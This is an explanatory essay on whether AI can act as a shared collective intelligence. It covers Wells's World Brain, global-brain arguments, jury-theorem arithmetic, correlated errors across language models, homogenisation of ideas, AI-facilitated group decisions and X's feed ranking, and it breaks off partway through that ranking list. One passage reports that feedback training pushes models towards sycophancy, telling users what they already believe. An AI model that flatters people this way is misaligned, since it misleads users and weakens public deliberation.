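# AI as a shared collective intelligence for society: the hope, the risks and the conditions

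## The proposal and where it comes from

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or judge questions together. Juries, markets, scientific fields and the volunteers who write Wikipedia all have some of it. In recent years, some scientists, officials and technology companies have proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the collective intelligence of a whole society by helping very large numbers of people weigh public questions together. Others expect the same systems to capture attention, narrow what people think and shift power to whoever runs them. The proposal is much older than the technology, and earlier versions have disappointed.

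Researchers do not all mean the same thing by the term. The review *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) separates the "wisdom of crowds", in which someone combines many independent judgements, often by averaging them, from the achievements of groups whose members actually work together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, give a strict definition that makes the idea measurable. Let fᵢ(x) be the result that member i reaches alone on problem x, and let g be the result that the group reaches under some way of interacting, I. The group shows collective intelligence when

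g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

that is, when it beats its best member and not merely its average one. Groups can also score below their members: *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) records the term "negative collective intelligence" for a collective that does worse than one of the individuals in it. Most of the interest lies in I. Adding people, or making each of them cleverer, need not help if they never take in what the others know.

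Deliberation means weighing reasons with others before deciding, rather than just counting existing opinions, and the internet has few tools for it. A search engine finds documents for one person's query. A feed picks posts that a person is likely to react to. A forum lets people answer each other, but nobody has to read the earlier answers, the same arguments keep returning, and the thread stops when people tire of it, usually without a result that anyone could act on. A deliberative layer would put a stated question to people, seek out missing views, sort the arguments so that newcomers could follow the debate, return the real points of disagreement to the participants, and end in a recommendation. MIT GOV/LAB's *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* describes "deliberative platforms" of roughly this kind, and paraphrases Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who compared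 a political conversation on Facebook to one in a nightclub.

Human facilitators already do all this for groups small enough to fit in a room. The new element is scale. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, puts it at tens of thousands of participants instead of dozens. Weinberg also thinks democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such a process.

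### From the World Brain to the web

In November 1936 the novelist H. G. Wells told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that the world already held much of the knowledge it needed but could not apply it. His main example was the peace conference of 1919. He thought the understanding needed for a stable settlement possibly existed in fragments in various people's heads, but nobody had assembled it. His other example was Franklin Roosevelt, who asked America's experts for guidance and found that they had nothing coherent ready.

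Wells (1938), in *World Brain*, proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia as the remedy. Editors would build it from extracts and quotations, chosen with the approval of authorities in each subject, and would revise it continually as universities and research institutes sent in new work. By 1937 he was calling it "a sort of mental clearing house", possibly a network with no single location, which would set conflicting statements side by side and so "compel men to come to terms with one another". His proposal therefore went beyond a reference work and already included much of the deliberative layer.

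Wells expected people to object that everyone would end up thinking alike. He replied that nobody's life is richer because the clocks in town all show different times. The reply is convincing for clocks and railway timetables, where any agreed answer will do, and for matters of settled fact. It is much less convincing for questions about how to live or whom to tax, where an early, widespread agreement might be wrong. Wells was uneasy himself. He warned against "an improvised knowledge dictatorship" and wanted the project to start from several places at once. Yet in the same paragraph as the warning, he asked for an intellectual authority strong enough to direct "our collective life".

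His brain was an institution with a staff, but later writers took the word more literally. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces the phrase "global brain" to the British physicist Peter Russell, who used it in 1982 to describe humanity growing into a single conscious organism. Russell hoped that meditation would help this happen. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts in fast enough contact. He put the brain at about 10 billion neurons and expected the Earth to have nearly 10 billion people soon. Heylighen, himself a leading advocate of the global brain, dismisses this argument. The usual figure for neurons is nearer 100 billion, and even a matching count would not explain how or why a new level should emerge.

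His own version does not require an awakening. In 1996 he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would strengthen the links people often followed in sequence and eventually merge them into one, much as a brain strengthens connections it uses often. The web would then anticipate what its users needed. With hindsight, the scheme has an obvious gap. A system that adapts to clicks becomes good at getting more of them, which may not give users what they need.

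The web's early admirers had political hopes for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence* describes how commentators credited social media with a part in Iran's protests of 2009 and Egypt's uprising of 2011. They called it a "liberation technology" that would give every citizen a voice without going through newspaper owners. By 2016, people were talking about a "post-truth" era.

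Many people now think that the web did not make society wiser. They usually explain that information became so plentiful that attention ran short, so people came to depend on algorithms to choose for them, and companies built those algorithms to maximise engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and time spent. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles and found that heavier use of social media and the internet generally went together with more exposure to misinformation, less trust in institutions and more polarisation, but also with more political knowledge and participation. These are mostly associations, and causes have proved hard to establish. In the United States, congressional voting records show the parties moving apart from the 1970s and 1980s, long before social media existed. It seems safe to say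 that the web made it much easier to publish opinions but did little to help people evaluate them.

### Perlmutter's essay and the present hope

The present hope depends on technology that Wells and Russell did not have. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write, summarise and converse. It estimates which words are likely to come next in a passage and produces text by choosing among them. A model with only this training continues documents and is not particularly geared towards helping anyone. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. In a common form, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to give the kind of answers those people prefer. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions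 towards a goal with little or no step-by-step direction. It might search for something, read what it finds, write to someone and try another route if it gets no reply.

Saul Perlmutter, who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, suggests in *Reinventing deliberation* (2023) that developers could use post-training, the stage that tunes language models to human responses, to favour goodwill and constructive exchange. Social media algorithms, he writes, "presumably" aim to keep people on a site so that they click on more advertising, and anger and outrage "apparently" do this well. In his view, the result is echo chambers and a public too polarised to solve its problems. Language models, however, can restate a position in terms that a different audience will understand and accept, and people might find goodwill and constructive exchange as exciting as the outrage.

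Perlmutter is right to hedge where he does. The essay gives no evidence that people would enjoy constructive conversation as much as a quarrel, and nearly everything else in it depends on this being true.

Satisfying people is also different from helping them think. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) points out that users tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, so training on their feedback pushes models towards agreeing with them, a fault called sycophancy. A model could satisfy two opponents by telling both that they were right. Developers would have to train on a rating that captures something else, perhaps whether people who disagree both find a summary fair, or whether they still approve of a decision a year later. Those ratings take longer to collect than a thumbs-up.

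Perlmutter writes that this need not be left to luck, but the route he calls "most optimistic" still depends heavily on it. Organisations that used constructive AI would outcompete everybody else, and demand would then spread the technology, just as A/B testing (showing two versions of a product to different users and keeping the one that performs better) apparently spread the polarising kind of social media. The comparison weakens the hope, because A/B testing favours whatever produces measurable gains within days for the company running the test. The gains from a wiser public decision arrive over years, and most of them go to people who never used the product.

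Perlmutter's other route is regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, and he suggests that auditors could track simple indices of polarisation or shared understanding. This route depends less on luck and more on whoever designs the index. He warns that the experiment might produce an apparent harmony around "a misunderstanding of reality", which would be harder to notice than failure. He therefore wants representative groups of citizens to oversee both the experiments and the measurements.

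### Four different machines

People who share this hope often have quite different systems in mind, so an argument about one system may not apply to another.

The simplest form is a shared adviser, meaning one AI system, or several similar ones, that many people consult on the same question. It is the closest to Wells's encyclopaedia, and it largely exists already. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the whole industry as "building a brain for the world", one that will be extremely personalised. He also concedes that a small fault multiplied by hundreds of millions of users can do great harm. Such an adviser need not connect its users with one another, so the people of a country could consult it all day without ever deliberating together.

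An AI mediator takes in what the members of a divided group have said and helps them find a statement they can accept. This version is closest to Perlmutter's essay, and it leaves the judging to the participants. An AI representative goes further by taking part in a deliberation on behalf of an absent person. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists research on both, along with more modest uses such as summarising comments. A mediator can favour one side's wording, and a representative can argue for something the absent person does not believe, without that person ever noticing.

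The remaining version is a global system with its own mind, and people would be parts of it, not just its users. It has had the most careful philosophical defence of the four, though it sounds the least practical.

### The Global Brain Argument

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, argues in four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system.
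2. At least one such system is a global brain: it adapts as a whole, has an integrated presence across the internet, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of that system, which both send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If all this holds, the people who are wired in become part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that wired-in humans do become part of one. Schneider does not claim that it would be conscious or have feelings.

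She regards the opening premise as already true, and by her definitions it is. "Hyperintelligent" sounds more demanding than her definition of it. The term covers superintelligence, which would outdo people at everything, but also what she calls savant systems, which far outdo people at some things and fall well short at others, so the chatbots of 2024 qualified.

The premise about nodes is similarly easy to meet. Brain implants would meet it, but so does a phone with a social media account, because the user's behaviour shapes the feed and the feed shapes the user. However, shoppers also affect prices and respond to them, so two-way feedback does not distinguish a brain from a market. The step from being a node to being a part nearly follows from the definitions, since Schneider already includes human users among the things a global brain may contain. She treats separately the question of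 whether a person's own mind grows as a result. She doubts that it does for people with laptops and finds it more plausible for people with well-integrated implants.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, and Schneider acknowledges that she does not know whether it is true. She expects it to become true within five to ten years of her writing, because companies and states have strong reasons to link their services. Her example is Google, whose search, mail, maps and documents share data and adjust to one another. Part of her uncertainty comes from "shadow megasystems", secret state networks that might draw on the public ones. That may be realistic, but it makes the premise hard for outsiders to test, because a hidden system might already satisfy it.

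Her definition also allows a global brain to be either "autonomous", framing and pursuing its own goals, or "leashed in", with an organisation in control. A large company's linked services could meet the leashed version fairly soon. The result would be a powerful company with a very good information system, but nothing with a mind of its own in the sense that makes the idea alarming. The argument can therefore succeed without proving the most striking claim people take from it, that an autonomous global brain will emerge.

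An experiment on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, offers some evidence on whether a larger mind forms when many AI systems simply meet. *Autoreflection* (2026) dates the network to 28 January 2026. Li and colleagues added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, when it hosted more than two million. Some of their posts contained very hard exam questions, some required members to combine information from several contributors, and the easiest required only simple coordination, such as counting in sequence. Collectively, the members did far worse on the hard questions than a single leading model. Most posts got no reply. When agents did engage with scattered information, though, they often combined it correctly, so Li and colleagues attribute the failure to low participation rather than lack of ability.

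This is evidence against the belief that scale is enough, which Mayer-Kress held about people. It is weaker evidence against Schneider, who expects integration because firms will build it. *Autoreflection* notes that some of the agents conversing on a similar site could be humans pretending to be agents, a doubt that applies to any such study.

Her "megasystem control problem" survives all this, because it doesn't require a global mind. Rival organisations design systems that interact, with results nobody planned, and no single company or government has the authority to correct the whole. A person inside may not be able to tell which systems are shaping what they see.

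### Closer to a market than to a mind

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social and cognitive scientists, think it is a mistake to describe large AI models in the vocabulary of minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they group the models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. Their clearest example is a price, which compresses an enormous number of facts about who wants what and who can make it, so that a buyer can act on those facts without knowing any of them. A language model does something comparable for text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

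Every such summary loses something. Before 2008, central banks steered by a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Models are likely to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, which is a problem for a system that is supposed to report the views of a whole society, including its minorities. Farrell and colleagues also observe that people had to fight for the institutions that tempered earlier technologies, such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance. This is a fair reply to the spontaneous route in Perlmutter's essay.

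Their sharp distinction between models and agents has held up less well. They wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling would not change this. A year later one of the four, James Evans, was describing agents that copy themselves, hand subtasks to the copies and recombine the results. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) still reject the idea of a single global mind. They expect a mixed society of people and agents that grows "like a city", and they want as much effort to go into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. These institutions would have defined roles, like those that let a courtroom function no matter who the judge is. Their evidence comes from inside single models, some of which reason better when they stage a debate among several viewpoints. This does not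 show that separate agents would reason well together, and they did not do so on MoltBook, which had no such roles.

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is more useful for AI as an adviser, mediator or representative, because it directs suspicion to things people can check: what the summary left out, who owns the system and who can correct it. Schneider's leashed global brain raises much the same questions, and only the autonomous version would need a different kind of answer.

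The proposal can be checked at each step of a collective decision. A society has to direct its attention to a question, establish the facts, gather people's views and find any common ground. It also has to delegate, since most people cannot attend most discussions, and then someone has to decide. AI can be used at any of these steps, and mistakes at one step affect the later ones. For example, an AI mediator may find wording that everybody accepts on a question that hardly matters, or broker a fair compromise between two camps that both relied on the same false figure.

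## When a group is wiser than its members, and what a shared adviser changes

Whether AI makes a group wiser depends both on how good its advice is and on whether the people who take the advice start making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are easy to overlook because each person may be doing better than before.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. A group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of voters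 n, it is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right.

If voters decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. On average, 60 or 61 of the 101 vote correctly, and only 51 are needed. The majority is wrong only if about ten more people than usual make a mistake at once, which rarely happens when they vote independently.

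The assumptions matter a great deal. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the group of 101 wrong about 98% of the time. Independence is even harder to achieve than competence. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the two are in fundamental tension. This may be because people mostly become competent by studying the same evidence and learning from each other, so they share mistakes. For example, if the only witness to a crime is a convincing liar, careful jurors will convict the wrong person, however many there are.

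The theorem also needs a correct answer to exist. It applies to whether a dam will hold, but not to how much a town should pay to protect a valley.

### One adviser for many voters

Now suppose the 101 voters have an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and a share s of them copy it while the others vote as before. When the adviser is wrong, every copier is wrong too, so the only correct votes come from the others. These make up about 0.6 × (1 − s) of the total, which is less than half once s exceeds one sixth, or 17 copiers in a group of 101.

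| Voters who copy | Majority correct when the adviser is right | Majority correct when the adviser is wrong | Majority correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99% | 81% | 98% |
| 17 | over 99% | 49% | 95% |
| 34 | over 99% | under 1% | 90% |

A few copiers help the group slightly. Once a third of the voters copy the adviser, the group is only as accurate as the adviser and makes about five times as many mistakes as it did without one. But each voter who copies is now right 90% of the time instead of 60%, so none has a personal reason to stop, and none could detect the group's loss of accuracy from their own record.

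A shared adviser can also make a group better. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time would gain a lot by all copying this adviser, since their own majority is right only 65% of the time. Copying makes a group worse only if the group was already more accurate than the adviser, and real groups are often less accurate than the theorem's. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites large analyses of professional forecasts in which the crowd's average was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random.

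A fair test of any AI system for groups should check whether the group does better with the system than without it, and better than the system does alone. It should also check whether everyone's remaining mistakes fall on the same questions, because later voting or averaging cannot remove shared mistakes.

An obvious precaution is to consult several advisers, but their disagreement may confuse people. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent advisers would visibly split, with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split about 61% of the time. Disagreement is therefore normal even in a reliable panel. A close vote does mean the majority is less likely to be right.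 With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people usually made more accurate decisions after seeing advice from several AIs, but they did not improve significantly when five AIs split almost evenly.

Agreement among advisers can be more worrying than disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a panel that splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, after allowing for question difficulty. An auditor could look for this without waiting for a disaster, but would need some questions with known answers to estimate the advisers' accuracy.

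### Guesses that cancel out

Many public questions call for a number, such as the cost of a railway. Here the relation between members and group is exact. Let the truth be θ, let the guesses be x₁, …, xₙ, and let their average be c. Each individual error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross-term, 2(xᵢ − c)(c − θ), averages to zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

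(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

In words, the group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses.

Suppose the truth is 50 and three people guess 40, 60 and 80. Their average guess is 60, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 367. The difference, 267, is the variance of the guesses. The three then talk, or consult the same source, and change their guesses to 58, 60 and 62. The average individual error falls to 103, but the variance falls to 3, so the group's error is still 100. The group has also lost a useful warning of its uncertainty, because the guesses now look like a confident consensus and their range no longer includes the truth.

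A different adviser could have done much better. If it had suggested 52 and each person had moved halfway towards it, the guesses would have been 46, 56 and 66. The average individual error would again have been 103, but the group's error would have dropped to 36. Anyone who measured only individual improvement would rate the two advisers equally.

The identity is often misread as a recommendation to maximise variety. Guesses of 0, 60 and 120 vary widely, but their average is 60, the same as for three guesses of 60. Spread helps when it comes from errors in opposite directions, so Douven defines the relevant diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

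### Social influence

People influenced each other's guesses long before AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students to estimate the same quantities several times and showed some of them other participants' answers between rounds. Their estimates became more alike but no more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how this happens. People shift towards the more common values, so if the crowd is biased, its estimates bunch more tightly around the biased answer.

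Influence can also help a group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of influence depended jointly on how centralised it was and how the first guesses were distributed. Listening to a few influential people helps if they happen to be nearer the truth than the crowd's average.

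A shared adviser is close to the most centralised arrangement possible, because one source reaches everyone and takes in little of what they would otherwise have told each other. It also differs from an influential neighbour because people consult it privately, so those who copy its answers can appear to have reached them independently.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for variety, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each problem solver has a few rules for improving a proposed solution and gets stuck when none of them helps. A group passes its best solution around, so one member can continue where another stopped. The best solvers tend to have similar rules and get stuck in the same places, so a randomly chosen group can beat a group of them. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this benefit superadditivity,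 because tools can achieve more together than separately.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson calls their argument "fundamentally flawed" and, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, presents it as an example of mathematics misused in social science. The theorem's assumptions almost guarantee that a sufficiently varied group wins. They require that, for any solution short of the best, someone in the pool of solvers can improve on it, and with a large enough pool the "group of the best" consists of copies of one solver. Romaniega (2023) extends the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the result in a defence of democracy, and accuses her and Page of misstating the theorem's hypotheses.

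Diversity may still help, but how much depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports from earlier research that diversity tends to matter more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, and less when they face a difficult technical or mathematical problem. A group also has to recognise a good answer when one of its members has it. In experiments in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of language models with more varied initial answers gained more from discussion. But when only a minority started with the right answer, discussion overwrote it 46–51% of the time.

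Some groups may be better at thinking together, whatever the task. Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed this in 2010, after finding that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. They called the common factor c. It was only weakly related to the members' intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking.

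The evidence since then is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined eight samples, totalling 857 groups, and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on separate group tasks, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Most of the studies had not controlled for members' own intelligence. According to *High-performing teams*, another review found that a single factor fitted only well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles and arithmetic. On tasks with conflict and mixed motives, which public decisions involve, the ability seemed to split into several. An AI that makes a group better at puzzles may therefore not make it better at settling a budget.

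### How alike the models are

If different companies' models made different mistakes, a society could protect itself by using many of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Some of this agreement must come from wrong answers that tempt people as well as machines. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs, so better models may not make more independent errors.

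Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked applicants with randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those rejections would be reasonable, since all the firms were filling the same job, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other chances of an interview.

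Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such similarity does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth using

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 items φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

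The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had been just as accurate individually but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas with independent errors the expected number would be fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

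"Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. On some of these, the models may share a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. However, the panel also failed to beat its best member by a meaningful amount on two other sets of sentences, where it was right more often (77.7% and 88.7%), and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. In these cases the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. The same measure for human annotators ranged from about 4 to 6.

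Forecasting shows a similar pattern, and its answers are firmer because events eventually settle the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies for probabilities on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites from earlier work for human forecasters.

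The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, so even excellent forecasts have correlated errors when outcomes are scored as 0 or 1. But the human crowd's average squared error on the same questions was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model, so a good part of the models' error was avoidable. The models were also older and may have seen some of the outcomes in training, though leaving out the suspect questions hardly changed the correlation.

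Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled. It therefore provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot a question they know nothing about.

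### The narrowing of ideas

Variety also matters before anyone votes, because a group cannot choose an option that nobody has suggested. Homogenisation is the loss of variety in what people think or write when they rely on the same systems.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. The researchers drew 50 answers per request from each model and compared them using software that gives texts with similar meanings a score close to 1. For 79% of the requests, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

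Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied to this result in detail in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. The original baseline used answers to unrelated requests, which Jiang and colleagues now describe as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas, compared with about 61% of all pairs in the original study under a setting meant to increase variety. A real effect therefore remains, but scores above 0.8 are two to three times as common as under the new baseline, rather than more than a thousand times as common as under the old one.

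Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, although the river metaphor was at least as dominant as the original study had suggested. It appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models might only be reproducing a human habit, but neither study compared their answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

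For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors on set topics. Some had no AI, some received AI suggestions for the metaphor itself, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The scores below show how close each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so a higher score means less variety.

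| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions narrowed the pool for both groups, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had contributed was no longer detectable. When the writers supplied the ideas themselves, the pool stayed about as varied as without AI. But when Dong and Yakura compared the explanations as well as the ideas, this pool was also narrower than without AI.

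A separate panel of 351 people, who did not know how the writers had produced the metaphors, gave higher ratings to those by writers who had received AI ideas. Writers therefore have the same incentive as the voter who copies the adviser, to do what helps them individually even though it harms the pool. Dong and Yakura note the same pattern in earlier experiments, where writers who took ideas from a language model, or wrote with one, produced work more similar to other users' work. Non-native speakers who used AI in their own language seemed to avoid this trade-off, contributing more variety and also getting better ratings, but the evidence on variety was only exploratory.

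Dong and Yakura tried to replace the missing variety with simulated people by giving three models the backgrounds of their real participants. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one narrowed by AI suggestions. The most varied simulated pool had about 75% of the variety of people working without AI. Raising the models' randomness closed the gap only when one of them began producing gibberish, with about one word in seven not in the dictionary. AI representatives could also lack variety if thousands of them run on one model.

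Homogenisation may be partly fixable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that simple changes in wording, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, made its answers measurably more varied. Companies could add such instructions themselves, without users having to do anything. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. Many of the new answers were also hard to classify.

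Jiang and colleagues accept that adjustments made while a model is in use can help, but they want developers to train models differently so that variety is the default. This makes sense because post-training usually teaches a model to maximise raters' approval. If most raters slightly prefer one good answer, the model will tend to give that answer to everybody. Several research groups have proposed training methods that reward variety, but Jiang and colleagues did not test any. More varied ideas would also not necessarily make factual errors less correlated, since a model that explains inflation with many different metaphors can still give the same wrong figure for it every time.

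### When AI has made groups more accurate

The clearest evidence that a shared adviser can help comes from two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The 576 participants were medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first experiment, 336 of them attended a workshop on ten real cases and then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. Some had AI assistance only during the workshop, some only during the classification, some during both and some during neither. The AI marked the suspicious spot, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%).

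The researchers then calculated how committees of three would have voted. Without AI, the committees were right on 70.5% of scans. With AI during the diagnoses, they reached 82.6%, slightly below the AI alone. With AI in the workshop as well, they reached 88.8%, which beat the AI alone.

Here the shared adviser made members' errors less alike, though one might expect the reverse. Committees without AI fell 5.1 percentage points short of what independent members with the same accuracy would have achieved. With AI in both stages, the shortfall was 2.0 points. Inexperienced people may already have tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same features of a scan misled them all, and the AI may have corrected many of these.

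They also did not simply copy it. Of the novices who had AI only while diagnosing, about two thirds disagreed with it on the scans it got wrong, compared with 23% on those it got right. The committees were hypothetical, so nobody could talk anyone else out of a correct diagnosis. AI in the workshop alone helped committees less, raising them only to 73.3%, and their errors were slightly more dependent than the unaided group's.

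AI can also help without offering an answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a "hidden profile" task, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share what they privately know. Three people had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that only they saw. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate. Groups in this situation typically spend their time repeating what everyone already knows.

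The facilitator was a language model that followed the group's text chat. After new messages, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an overlooked option, and it intervened only if a score exceeded 70 out of 100. It did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best one. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. When the facilitator wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and when it wrote to each member privately, another 26 of 46 did.

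The information members shared gives some support to the intended explanation. Groups with the public facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not clearly different from having no facilitator, yet they did as well as the groups with the public one.

Part of the gain may have come from agreement itself. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right person, and facilitation made unanimous votes of any kind much more common. Some of the extra successes could be groups in which two members would have been right anyway and the third was persuaded to agree. That would achieve less than uncovering hidden information, and when the majority was wrong, the same push towards agreement would remove the one dissenting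 vote.

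## How social media feeds direct attention, and whether AI can direct it better

A society can only deliberate about things its members have noticed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of American adults say social media is their main source of news. On most platforms, software picks the posts users see first, largely by predicting which ones will get a reaction.

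### How a feed ranks posts

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, was the first very large platform to publish much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the version released in 2025 fills the default "For You" feed:

1. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts.
2. It removes posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen.
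3. A model estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying to or reposting it.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. If pₖ is the probability of reaction k and wₖ is its weight, the score is S = Σ wₖpₖ.
5. It adjusts the scores. By default, the code multiplies a score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply.
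6. It filters out some flagged posts, puts the rest in order and inserts advertisements.

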